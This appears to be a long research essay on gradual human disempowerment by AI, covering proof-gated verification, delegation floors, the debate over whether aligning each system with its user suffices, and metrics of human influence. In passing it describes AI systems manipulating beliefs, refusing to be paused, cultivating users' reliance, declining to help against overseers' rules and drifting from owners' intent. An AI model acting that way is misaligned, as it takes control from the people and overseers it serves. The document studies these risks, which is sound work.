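| 5 | 590 | 590 |
| 6 | 531 | 531 |
| 7 | 478 | 500 |
| 10 | 349 | 500 |
| 12 | 282 | 500 |

After ten years, people make 35 percent of the kinds of decision, and their share falls below 30 percent in year 12. By then the verifier has accepted 718 proofs, all of them sound. If the process continues, the share approaches zero, so the specifications do not guarantee people any minimum share.

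Now suppose the country keeps a public register of how many kinds of decision people still make. To delegate another kind, an agency must also prove that at least 500 will remain afterwards. For six years this requirement blocks nothing. In year 7, agencies apply to delegate 53 kinds, with evidence of harmlessness as good as in earlier applications. The gate approves 31 applications and blocks 22, and from then on people's share stays at 50 percent. The proof is that people start with 1,000 kinds and no approved delegation can take the number below 500.

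Proof-gating can therefore protect an aggregate property. Each proof still accompanies a single output, but it now covers that output and the shared register together, so checking it requires both. Proofs about single outputs leave a gap between safe outputs and a safe society because their scope is too narrow, but closing that gap is not logically impossible.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no general method can decide, for every possible AI agent, whether it will run a dangerous program, and that agents which are safe alone can be unsafe together. These results cover arbitrary systems, so they don't rule out a system designed to be easy to check, as the register is. The paper also notes that a group of agents is just a bigger agent, and that its safety is decidable when memory and running time have finite limits, though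 checking it often takes far too much computation. It also warns that separate monitors, each watching one agent, can miss what a monitor with access to all of them would detect. In practice the agents may belong to different owners, each with its own safety checks.

The register has to overcome the same difficulty. It needs shared records and an agreed way of counting, or an agency could describe twenty kinds of decision as one. It also needs to cover everyone, because if a contractor delegates without registering, the proofs remain valid but rest on a wrong number. Even a complete list of delegations would not be enough. If the country creates 600 new kinds of decision and gives them to AI from the start, people make only 500 of the 1,600, or 31 percent, although no agency has crossed the floor.

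Finally, some authority has to be able to refuse. This may be the hardest requirement politically, because the 22 agencies that the gate turns away in year 7 have done nothing wrong and want to improve their services. If a rival country has no such limit and grows faster, competition will add to the pressure to relax it. But governments already cap some totals, such as fishing catches.

The country could also divide the floor among its ministries instead of keeping a central register. If twenty ministries each have fifty kinds of decision, and each ministry provably leaves at least 25 of them to humans, their guarantees entail a national floor of 500. This needs less coordination but is more rigid, because a ministry with mostly routine work could delegate no more than one with mostly sensitive work. It also doesn't solve the problem of new decisions.

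Counting every kind of decision equally is crude. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. People who handed over 900 routine matters but kept the budget, the courts and the constitution might be better off than people who kept 500 trivial ones.

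### What exactly should people not lose?

There are at least two ways to state the aggregate property besides a floor on the human share, and they differ in what evidence could show a violation. The classification below is this report's own. Dalrymple and colleagues mention hyperproperties, counterfactual queries and a probabilistic branching-time logic as possible ingredients of a specification, but don't use them to classify human influence.

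**A floor.** Formal verification calls the record of one run of a system a trace. In the 1980s, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider worked out what makes something a safety property of a trace. In the formal definition, which *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) sets out, every violation shows up after a finite time, and nothing that happens later can undo it. (Dalrymple and colleagues point out that they use "safety" more broadly.)

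"People always make at least 500 kinds of decision" is a safety property in this strict sense. It applies to the joint history of all the agencies, since the records of one agency would not show a violation. A monitor that sees the joint history can enforce a safety property by blocking the step that would break it, which is how the register works.

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss, so we might want to require only that people always recover after falling below 500, rather than that they never do. No finite record can refute this weaker requirement, because the recovery might still come later. It is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. The strict floor forbids some temporary declines that would do no lasting harm, but people can tell when it has been violated.

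Human influence could also mean that the result would have been different if people had chosen otherwise. We can't tell this from one history alone. If residents vote for lower rents and rents fall, they might have fallen anyway. To find out whether the vote made a difference, we would have to compare the actual result with what would have happened after a different vote.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides the formal framework for such comparisons. A trace property classifies individual runs as acceptable or unacceptable, while a hyperproperty classifies whole sets of runs. One well-known hyperproperty is noninterference. In the version given in *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020), changing only a secret input must not change the output. The rule that the benefits office must treat two records alike if they differ only in nationality has the same structure. Human influence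 is close to the opposite, since changing what people choose *should* change the result.

This reversal limits what records can prove. Two runs that differ only in the secret input but have different outputs are enough to refute noninterference, because they show that the secret has leaked. Refuting influence would require ruling out every choice that people have not yet tried. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) proves a related result for deterministic programs, that no finite set of finite runs can refute a requirement that at least a certain amount of information flows from input to output. So even a complete city archive could not prove by itself that votes had stopped mattering. An investigator would have to examine how the city makes its decisions. One can examine a program by reading its code or running it again with a different input, but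 nobody can rerun an election with different votes.

People's influence over each AI system doesn't automatically add up to influence over the outcome. Suppose residents vote on whether to raise the housing allowance by $50 a month. The benefits software implements the result, and landlords' pricing software raises rents by $50 if the allowance goes up. Both systems respond to the vote, but tenants have the same amount left after rent whichever way it goes.

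**Reversible delegation.** A third possibility is to let people delegate as much as they like, as long as they can always recover what they have given up. In computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures, this is AG EF *h*, where *h* means that people make at least 500 kinds of decision. AG means "at every point in every possible future", and EF means "some possible future from here reaches". The formula therefore requires that, from any situation the country could end up in, at least one possible future leads to a situation where *h* is true.

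This property also depends on more than the actual history. Two countries could have identical histories of AI systems taking over every decision. If one kept training officials and reserved the legal right to take decisions back, it might have a way back that the other lacks. Reaching a point with no way back closely matches permanent disempowerment as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines it.

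A world model designed for other proofs may not work for proving that recovery is possible. If the model includes extra futures that could never happen, a proof that something bad happens in none of its futures still holds. But a proof that a good future exists may rely on one of the impossible ones, such as a recovery that requires training 10,000 caseworkers in a month. A sound proof needs a model in which every recovery it relies on could really happen. The same caution applies to proofs that people's choices make a difference.

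AG EF is also fairly weak. It requires only that a path back to human influence always exists, even if that path depends on the cooperation of whoever owns the AI systems. Other logics can express the stronger requirement that people have a strategy for regaining their influence whatever the owners do.

None of the three properties guarantees the others. If officials formally made 500 kinds of decision but approved everything an AI system recommended, the floor would hold even though their choices made no difference. A country could also fall below the floor and still have a reliable way back. People would have to decide which of these properties they want before anyone could prove that a society will keep its influence.

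### Harmless torturers and a lost railway

Philosophers and economists knew long before modern AI that individually acceptable acts can add up to an unacceptable result. Their examples show that this can happen in different ways, and a shared counter prevents only some of them.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button once, which increases the current in every victim's machine by an amount too small to feel. After a thousand presses, all the victims are in severe pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If a gate required only a proof that each press makes no noticeable difference, it would approve all thousand presses.

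The total in Parfit's case is relatively easy to control because it grows by tiny additions. Someone could measure the current and stop approving presses while it is still at a safe level. The thousand-decision model works the same way, so tracking one number is enough to protect the floor.

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that in cases like Parfit's, if a victim is comfortable before the first press and in agony after the last, some press must have made a difference he could notice. Each torturer therefore risks making that press, so his act has an expected harm. Julia Nefsky replied the same year that no such press need exist. If Kagan is right, a gate could do more with individual outputs than the thousand-decision model suggests, because it could assess each delegation by its expected contribution to the loss of influence. But calculating that contribution would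 require estimating how many others will delegate and what happens when they do, so the verifier would again need information about the whole society.

In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn described a different kind of case, in which Ithaca, a town in upstate New York, lost its passenger trains. The railway was the only way in and out that worked in all weather, but in good weather people preferred to drive or fly. Each of these choices was reasonable and cost the railway only one fare, but together they left it unable to cover its costs, and the service ended for everyone. Residents might have been willing to pay something each year to keep a train for snowy days, but nobody had offered them that choice, only the choice of how to make each trip.

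The damage here comes at a threshold. One lost fare makes hardly any difference to the other passengers until the railway closes. The benefits office could face a similar threshold if it can recover from losing most of its experienced caseworkers, but only while enough remain to train new ones. A counter helps only if its limit is on the safe side of the threshold, and people may not know where the threshold is until they have crossed it. If the courts lost their ability to review automated decisions when the human share fell to 60 percent, a floor of 50 percent would be too low.

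Kahn's example does not show that small decisions always lead to a bad result. Keeping the trains might have cost more than all the residents together would have paid. Similarly, the people in the thousand-decision model might be happy to keep only 282 kinds of decision and have more free time. We can't learn this from the harmlessness proofs, because each proof covers only a single delegation and not all of them together.

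Interactions are the hardest case because the harm depends on how the acts combine, not on how many there are. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two agents each have a different capability and a forbidden result requires both, so the agents can reach it only together. Spera, who works for an AI company and has filed for a patent on a related method, concedes that logicians and security researchers have long known about this effect. He also found that 42.6 percent of 900 AI tool-use sequences from public benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. This suggests that joint dependencies are common, but it doesn't show that dangerous ones are.

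Groups of language models can go wrong in a similar way. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that when models deliberate in sequence, the outcome can change greatly depending on the order they contribute in, and early judgements spread whether or not they are correct. These problems persisted across model families and sizes, so replacing each model with a better one would not necessarily solve them.

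Kulveit and colleagues describe an interaction on the scale of a society. Suppose AI takes over most paid work, and the government taxes the profits and gives everyone an income. The payments repair much of the economic damage, but they leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. A verifier could correctly accept a proof that every household is financially better off with the payments. The register of public decisions might show no change, because elected politicians could still set the tax and the payment themselves. To rule out a resulting loss of influence for citizens, the verifier would need a world model that predicts how a government treats people whose money it doesn't need.

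## Whether aligning each AI system with its user would be enough

Some AI safety researchers think single-system alignment, in which each AI system does what its own user or developer intends, would be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Nobody would need to prove how a government will treat people whose money it no longer needs, because people could ask their AI systems for a forecast and act on it in time. Kulveit and colleagues disagree, and the dispute also bears on how much proof-gating could achieve.

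### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call the AI system in a benefits office safe could mean any of three things:

- *The output meets its specification.* Each housing payment follows the formal rules.
- *The system does what its user intends.* The user here is the director of the office, not the claimant.
- *The institution serves people.* The office helps families stay housed, and residents can change how it treats them.

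An output can meet its specification even when the system isn't doing what the director wants. Suppose the rules cap hardship payments at $500 a month, and the director wants them to go to the families closest to eviction. Complaints lowered the system's ratings during training, so it now pays the most to claimants who are likely to complain. Every payment is within the limit, so the verifier correctly accepts every proof. The director may not notice for a long time, because families about to lose their homes often have little energy left to complain.

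Suppose instead that the system does exactly what the director intends. The council has told her to cut spending by a tenth, so she asks the system to do it within the law. It finds every lawful ground for refusing claims and writes letters that few claimants understand well enough to appeal. The office no longer serves the residents, even though the system is aligned with its user.

An institution can also serve people without any of these technical guarantees, as many offices do today with error-prone caseworkers and no AI.

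### Why alignment might be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in online discussions of *Gradual Disempowerment* that alignment would be enough if it added little to the cost of AI systems. Humans own the capital and hold the official positions, and each of them could then have a very capable AI representative that knows their interests in detail. Before changing how they run an organisation, shareholders or ministers could ask how the change would affect their own power, and choose something else if they would lose it.

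This doesn't depend on altruism, and Greenblatt thinks much of it doesn't depend on coordination either, because people with power usually want to keep it. He also thinks AI systems could run a company while its owners still decided how to spend the profits. If a few organisations escaped human control anyway, everyone else's advisers would notice, and people could go to court.

Greenblatt cited earlier comments by two alignment researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, on Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The essay tells stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. In one of them, automated companies trade more and more with one another and gradually stop benefiting humans. Kosoy replied that these companies' AI systems were failing to serve their owners, which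 is an ordinary alignment failure. Christiano asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine in the company had it. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

Critch answered that the board itself would end these conversations. Regular meetings to correct the AI chief executive would slow the company down, so the board would tell the AI to carry on without them, even if the AI warned that the results would fit the board's wishes less well. Each board would want the other boards to stop doing this. Christiano replied that a system which satisfies its owners at every step while drifting from what they really want is a central example of misalignment.

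They partly disagree about what "aligned" means. If a system counts as aligned only when its owners don't end up dispossessed, then alignment protects owners almost by definition, and the hard part is building an aligned system. If alignment means following the board's instructions, Critch's story can happen with aligned systems. Asking what the board intends doesn't settle the matter, because it intends both to move faster and to stay in control.

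A more substantive disagreement is over how much people would lose by keeping humans in control. Christiano thinks they would lose too little for competition to matter much. He imagined someone who saves 95 percent of their income while the average is 99 percent, and estimated that their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to the savings rate, their share would fall by only about 31 percent.

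That example takes alignment for granted. Greenblatt also considered two competing AI companies, only one of which cares whether humans stay in charge. The careful company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, so it would win half the time if alignment took no time. If alignment takes it one month and succeeds half the time, its chance of winning with humans in control is 2/6 × 1/2, or one in six. Greenblatt regards this as a failure to solve alignment, not as gradual disempowerment. That seems fair, but the example also shows how much his argument depends on alignment being "cheap".

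### The strategy-stealing assumption

Greenblatt's argument rests on an idea that Christiano (2019) set out more generally in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence that people can later use for whatever they decide they want, like money.

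The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which players take turns placing pieces and an extra piece never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself, so the second player cannot have one. Similarly, humans can match an AI system without copying it move by move, as long as an equally good strategy exists for them and they have aligned AI systems that can find it and carry it out.

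If the assumption holds, humans who start with 99 percent of the world's resources should keep about 99 percent of the influence. They could lose some of it, however, because people also care about things other than the distant future. Christiano considers an unaligned AI that has 1 percent of resources and spends all of it on future influence, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI's share of the spending is then 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9 percent. He expects this large gain to happen once and not to continue until the AI has everything.

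A participant in the 2025 discussion applied the same reasoning to people who ignore good advice. They would lose influence, but those who listened would keep theirs, so humanity as a whole would not lose everything. If only 1 percent of people listened, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold. This protection is much weaker than it first appears, because almost everyone could lose their say without refuting the assumption. The outcome would then be close to the concentration of power that some critics expect anyway.

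Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, made a related objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. He argued that an AI system that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than a rival with no user to hold it back. For example, a user may fail to understand a complicated strategy, which makes that strategy hard to steal. Christiano answered that he had in mind instructions more like "make me money" while keeping the user in control of the company, rather than narrow ones such as starting a car company.

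Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing described much smaller wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Dai worried that Christiano used the narrow meaning to argue that a system was safe and the broad one to argue that it was competitive. Christiano replied that the small wishes belonged to an intermediate stage of training, and that the finished system should follow what its user would want on reflection. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also means the adviser has to judge what its user would want if they thought harder than they ever have.

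### Advisers and the people they advise

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that an AI adviser that satisfies people's existing preferences would make them wiser. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* he called this, half seriously, a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". Hugo Chávez could have asked the best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have told him the controls would do harm. He didn't ask, didn't listen, or wanted something else. It isn't clear why a president with an AI adviser would behave differently.

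Byrnes gives other examples. Religious fundamentalists who hear that an AI system talks people out of their faith will choose another system. People who want to believe something may use AI debates to find better rationalisations for it. American officials obstructed COVID testing early in the pandemic, and Byrnes doubts that any of them would have asked an adviser whether obstruction was a good idea. Junior officials would have asked about standard procedure, and senior ones about how to avoid embarrassment. An honest adviser could answer both questions correctly without changing the policy.

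People may be able to protect their own share of influence by listening to their AI system's advice, but an agreement also requires others to listen to theirs. Byrnes imagines that half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to stop a race to remove human oversight, while the other half think the idea is stupid. The race continues, and the people who took the advice are caught up in it.

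Even a person who listens carefully may have conflicting preferences, which Kulveit calls the self-unalignment problem. An AI system that extrapolates from those preferences could end up almost anywhere. For example, a council member may want to cut taxes this year and also want residents to be able to run the city's services in twenty years. She will probably choose automation if her AI adviser talks mainly about the tax cut, but she may pay to train caseworkers if it talks mainly about dependence on automation. She could endorse either choice, so her preferences alone don't determine which advice is loyal.

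Developers could design AI advisers to favour the preferences people endorse after reflection. Byrnes thinks this might be good, but the extra wisdom would then come from the developers, not the user. An adviser that steered people towards protecting their influence would already be exercising some of that influence for them. Good human advisers also do this, and we don't usually say that a doctor disempowers her patient by emphasising long-term risks, but one doctor does not advise a whole country. Kulveit himself says that the values of existing AI systems sometimes seem surprisingly sane when extrapolated, although he doesn't think anyone has a good answer to the problem.

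Aligning each system with its user also depends on who the user is. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that organisations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI systems. Chief executives and prime ministers direct their institutions but also serve those institutions' needs. An aligned system in a ministry might conclude that avoiding disempowerment requires massive government reform, then decline to help because its overseers forbid advice that could destabilise the state.

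Greenblatt accepts that aligning every AI system to an organisation's mission would be dangerous, but he expects people to be too savvy to give up their own power this way. This is fairly convincing for a majority shareholder, though less so for a resident who has never controlled the benefits office. Her own AI adviser may tell her, accurately, that she is losing influence and can't stop it alone.

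### Two firms and their advisers

A small game shows how good advice can fail to prevent a bad outcome. Two competing firms each decide whether to keep humans in control or delegate everything to AI. The numbers are invented and measure how well each firm's owners do overall, counting both profit and lasting control. Firm A's result comes first.

| | B keeps human control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
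| **A keeps human control** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating gets A 4 instead of 3 if B keeps human control, and 2 instead of 1 if B delegates. A loyal adviser therefore recommends delegating in both cases, and B's adviser does the same. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Even if their advisers warned them about this in detail, neither firm can do better by keeping human control on its own.

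The advice changes if both firms make a binding agreement to keep humans in control. Suppose an inspector has probability *q* of catching a firm that breaks the agreement, and a firm that is caught pays a fine *p*. Delegating gains a firm 1 whatever its rival does, so keeping the agreement is better when the expected fine, *qp*, is greater than 1. If the inspector catches half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 2.

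The firms might keep their agreement without a court if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each values next year's result at 90 percent of this year's, and each will delegate permanently once it discovers the other has cheated. A firm that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and 2 a year from then on, while each firm gets 3 a year if both stay honest. Cheating leaves a firm worse off if its rival finds out within six years.

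These conditions don't look demanding, which supports the optimists. AI advisers could draft the agreement, watch for violations and explain to both boards what they would lose without it. Kosoy suggested that aligned systems that are bad at cooperating could design ones that cooperate better, and that even a small chance of their rivals becoming more cooperative would give them reason to do the same. Proofs of compliance might also help rivals trust each other.

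An agreement to automate less is harder to sustain among hundreds of firms. A firm that delegates to AI in retaliation against a cheat also hurts the firms that kept their promise, and a cheat that grows quickly may soon be too big to punish. Antitrust law, which Critch mentioned, can also get in the way, because such an agreement between competitors could look like a cartel.

Governments could make the agreement for them. Carl Shulman, a researcher who sided with Kosoy and Christiano in the discussion of Critch's essay, argued that the governments with enough power to force a slowdown are few enough to bargain with each other. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China had roughly two-fifths of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI industry. They have also avoided nuclear war with each other. Shulman thinks the leaders would probably act if their own AI advisers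 told them that unregulated competition would kill them. But he accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks.

Critch doubted that the warning would come in time for leaders to act on it. In his scenario, a business culture with less concern for human control develops inside one country, too gradually to prompt a meeting between governments. By the time it threatens a second country, the first country's leaders are too weak to suppress it, and the second country copies it. He personally estimated at least a 10 percent chance that such a race between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, and said his estimate had fallen over the previous three years.

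Better negotiators might also fail in new ways. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked whether states in an arms race would make peace if each had a superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might instead race to make irreversible threats, or refuse a complicated settlement for fear of losing power under it later. The co-author was unsure whether collective problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. Shulman responded to a similar scenario by saying that capable advisers should be able to forecast and warn about this danger too.

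Greenblatt would also dispute the numbers in the game. If owners can delegate every decision and keep control of the profits, the result when both firms delegate might be 5 each. Then there is no dilemma, and both advisers are right to recommend delegation. But the table shows payoffs only for the owners. Advisers loyal to the two firms could negotiate an agreement that leaves workers, residents and everyone else with less influence. Greenblatt said that the typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring.

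The two sides partly agree on the remedy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects humans to lose control through competitive selection even if every AI system obeys its user. He still thinks that asking an aligned, superhuman AI system how to prevent this "could work" as a fallback, but he worries mainly that people may have taken irreversible steps before they ask. Kulveit and colleagues' proposals also include AI delegates and better tools for collective bargaining.

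AI-brokered agreements are therefore a credible solution when a few parties want the same outcome and can detect cheating in time, but they offer much less to people who take no part in the negotiations.

### Why the argument doesn't carry over to proof-gating

The optimists' case depends on aligned AI systems that would notice a dangerous trend, tell their users about it and help them negotiate. A proof that a housing payment follows the rules contains no forecast of the city's future. The system that produced the payment might not have a forecast, or it might have one and choose not to share it. Because the gate assumes nothing about the system's motives, an accepted proof is not evidence that the system would warn anyone.

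A gate that releases only outputs with an accepted proof that they are true would even block the advice on which Greenblatt's argument relies. A warning that residents are losing their influence is a prediction about a whole society, and nobody has a world model from which to prove it. Operators could set a weaker specification for advice, for example that every figure must match a public record, but a report could meet it and still leave out the most important danger.

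Someone who believes that single-system alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment therefore needs a further argument to conclude that proof-gating would too. For example, they might argue that gates would let people use powerful systems safely while they learn to build advisers they can trust. In that case the advisers would protect against disempowerment, and the gates would help only if people built those advisers and listened to them.

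## Attempts to define and measure human influence

An adviser can warn people that they are losing influence without having an exact definition of it, but a verifier can't check anything without one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. Several candidates exist, and four imaginary countries help to show where they disagree:

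- *The sole ruler.* One person decides everything, and AI systems carry out the orders. Nobody else can change anything.
- *The rich citizens.* Incomes have multiplied, but nothing that citizens do affects public policy.
- *The faithful representatives.* Voters have freely chosen AI systems to represent them. The systems do what the voters want, and the voters can dismiss them.
- *The unusable right.* Anyone may still appeal against a housing decision, but nobody on the tribunal understands the decisions well enough to overturn one.

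Most people would say that humans have lost influence in every country except the one with faithful representatives, so a definition that implies a loss in that country may be too strict.

### Economic and political statistics

Labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60 percent for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues read these figures as signs that the economy is still mainly people producing things for other people. They propose tracking labour's and AI's separate shares of GDP, the fraction of corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation.

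Statistical offices already publish labour's share of national income. To calculate AI's share, they would have to separate AI from all other capital, which is hard when, for example, a hospital buys a scanner with AI built in. Companies would have to report which decisions they delegate to AI, using a common rule for what counts as one decision. Anyone can count the pages and cross-references in a law, but these counts are only a rough guide to whether people can still understand it without AI.

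All of these figures could look healthy under the sole ruler if most people still worked for wages. A similar count of public decisions would also give a false alarm in the country with faithful representatives, because AI would make most decisions on the voters' behalf.

Labour's share of GDP is also a flawed measure of influence because a retired person earns no wages but can vote as effectively as anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues and their critics disagree about whether a whole society could live like this and keep its influence. A specification that defined influence as labour's share would settle that dispute by definition. The figure is more useful as a sign that one source of people's bargaining power is shrinking.

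### Counting the outcomes people can bring about

A more direct approach is to ask how much difference a person's actions can make. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined a quantity they called empowerment, which is the most information that someone's actions can carry to later states of the world:

𝔈 = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*A* is the person's action and *S*′ is the later state. *I*(*A*; *S*′) is the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits an observer learns about the action by seeing the state. The maximum is over all the probability distributions *p*(*a*) the person could use to choose an action.

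If a tenant's actions can reliably produce four distinguishable outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With two outcomes it is 1 bit, and with only one it is zero, even if she can fill in many different forms. Unreliability also lowers empowerment. If the benefits office offers her two payment schedules but enters the wrong one 11 percent of the time, that choice gives her only about half a bit.

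To calculate empowerment, we need a model of what each action leads to, but we don't need to know what the tenant wants. The measure therefore ignores how important a choice is. A choice of four colours for her front door counts as 2 bits, while a choice between keeping her home and losing it counts as 1. Even a right to an appeal that always fails can add to her empowerment, if appealing produces a rejection letter she wouldn't otherwise have received. To avoid these results, someone has to decide which differences between later states matter.

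Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count goals instead. They are designing an objective for AI systems to pursue, but a specification could use the same formulas. A goal here is any set of world states that a person might want. The calculation has three main steps:

1. For each possible goal *g*, a model of the world and of human behaviour gives *C*_g, which is roughly the probability that the person would reach *g* if she pursued it, with a discount for delay.
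2. Her individual power is *I* = log₂ Σ *C*_g^ζ, summed over all her possible goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2.
3. The power of everyone together is *P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), summed over people. The parameter ξ controls how strongly the least powerful people affect the total.

A further formula combines *P* over future years, with extra weight on bad periods and bad luck.

Heitzig and Potham derive their formula for individual power from axioms. For example, a goal that someone cannot reach must add nothing to her power, and her total power over two unconnected parts of her life must be the sum of her power over each. The exponent ζ gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. If ζ is 2 and delay is ignored, a person who can certainly reach any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. Someone who succeeds only half the time would need sixteen possible goals to have as much, because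 16 × (1/2)² = 4.

The method avoids having to find out people's actual goals, which are hard to infer and often change, but it requires a model of how people would behave if they had each possible goal and what would happen as a result. No one has such a model for a society, and Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation and empirical testing to a companion paper.

Their formula also gives every goal the same weight, so the rich citizens' private gains can outweigh their loss of political influence. Treat the citizens as one person who can secure any of eight private outcomes and, independently, either of two housing policies. Their power is then 3 + 1 = 4 bits. After decades of growth, they can secure any of 64 private outcomes but have no say over policy, so their power is 6 + 0 = 6 bits. Their measured power has risen by half, although they have lost all their political influence.

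*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) explains why value judgements are hard to avoid when measuring influence. If Anna can bring about every future that Ben can, she has at least as much power as he does, whatever either of them wants. But many people cannot be ranked this way. A wealthy person who is housebound and a poor person who can travel each have options the other lacks, so to score them both, someone has to decide how much each option is worth. Similarly, the rich citizens have gained some options and lost others. Any single figure for their influence depends on a value judgement about how much private choices count relative to public policy, even if the specification expresses that judgement as a number.

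### Whose influence counts, and how to add it up

Suppose ten residents each have 3 bits of power, and then one gains control of everything and has 30 bits while the other nine have none. The sum is 30 bits in both cases, but Heitzig and Potham's total, with ξ = 1, falls from about −0.3 to −3.2. The totals are used only for comparison, so it doesn't matter that they are negative. Giving the ruler even more power would barely change the total. One of their axioms requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged, so the ruler's power can't offset everyone else's loss.

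Under the formula, each additional person with limited power lowers the total, so a country could appear to lose influence just because its population grew. Anyone using the formula to compare different years would have to correct for this.

Measuring people one at a time can also miss power that they have only as a group. Suppose an election has two candidates and 10,001 voters, and all but one of the voters choose as if by tossing a coin. The remaining voter decides the result only if the others tie, which has a probability of about 0.8 percent, so her empowerment is about 0.00005 bits. Adding up the same measure for every voter gives less than half a bit. Yet the electorate as a whole can elect either candidate, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. In a less evenly divided electorate, the individual figures would be even closer to zero, although the voters would still be choosing their government.

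A specification therefore has to include groups as well as individuals. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, any entity that can set goals can be in control, including a sports team, a company or a loose research community. AI systems also count as entities if they behave in a sufficiently goal-directed way. Anyone measuring *human* influence would have to decide how to classify a company that AI runs on behalf of human shareholders, and that decision might determine whether they judge an economy full of such companies to be a success or a catastrophe.

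We also wouldn't want to preserve everyone's present influence. When a city protects tenants from arbitrary eviction, landlords lose some influence over their tenants' lives, as the law intends. A rule that nobody may ever lose influence would forbid correcting such injustices.

Helping one person can unintentionally disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested AI assistants in simulated environments that contained a user, a bystander and movable boxes. Assistants designed to maximise the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander at a rate of 56 percent when they had to stand next to a box to move it, and 31 percent when they could move any box from anywhere. For assistants that tried to infer the user's goal, the rates were 61 and 58 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. A more capable assistant did not always do more damage, possibly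 because it had more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander.

Counting everyone helps with this problem but doesn't remove it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which presents an earlier version of Heitzig and Potham's metric, acknowledges that an AI system pursuing total human power might redistribute power between people, manipulate their beliefs or sometimes refuse to let them pause it. The paper argues that it isn't clear whether these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power. This defence is weak if the total leaves out something people care about. Residents who discovered that an AI system had misled them to raise their score would have good reason to think the score was wrong.

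### What people can guarantee for themselves

Oberman defines a person's power as what she can secure no matter what an AI adviser tells her. A fraction ε of her behaviour follows the advice. For any set of preferences *u*, her guaranteed value *W*_u is the best result she can achieve by her own choices if the adviser sends the worst possible messages. If the adviser could recommend anything she might have done anyway, a higher ε never raises *W*_u and usually lowers it.

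The adviser's kindness makes no difference to the guarantee. Oberman draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person is unfree if she depends on someone else's arbitrary will, even if that person treats her well. Extending the definition from advisers to governments implies that the subjects of a generous sole ruler have lost their influence, which seems right. But it also implies that voters with faithful representatives have lost some of theirs, which is harder to accept.

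The definition is good at capturing how reliance builds up. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an AI assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later she can't work out the route alone. The model describes this as

ε_(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε_t + η(1 − ε_t),

where η is how much a message increases reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If she starts by following 10 percent of the advice, with η at 5 percent and δ at 1 percent, she follows 44 percent after ten rounds and 72 percent after thirty.

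An assistant can build a user's reliance on it by recommending exactly what she would have done anyway, so a check on how far each message changes her behaviour would find nothing. The incentive to do this also depends on how long the relationship lasts. In one of Oberman's worked examples, the best strategy for an adviser that wants approval involves cultivating reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. A developer who certified the system's influence using only short sessions could easily miss the problem.

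To measure ε, a researcher would need to know what people would have done without the advice. One way to find out would be to withhold it at random, which is feasible for driving directions but not for a treaty negotiation. The model also omits people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. Oberman leaves changes in what people want for future work, so ε would not reflect the influence of an adviser that persuaded its user to want less.

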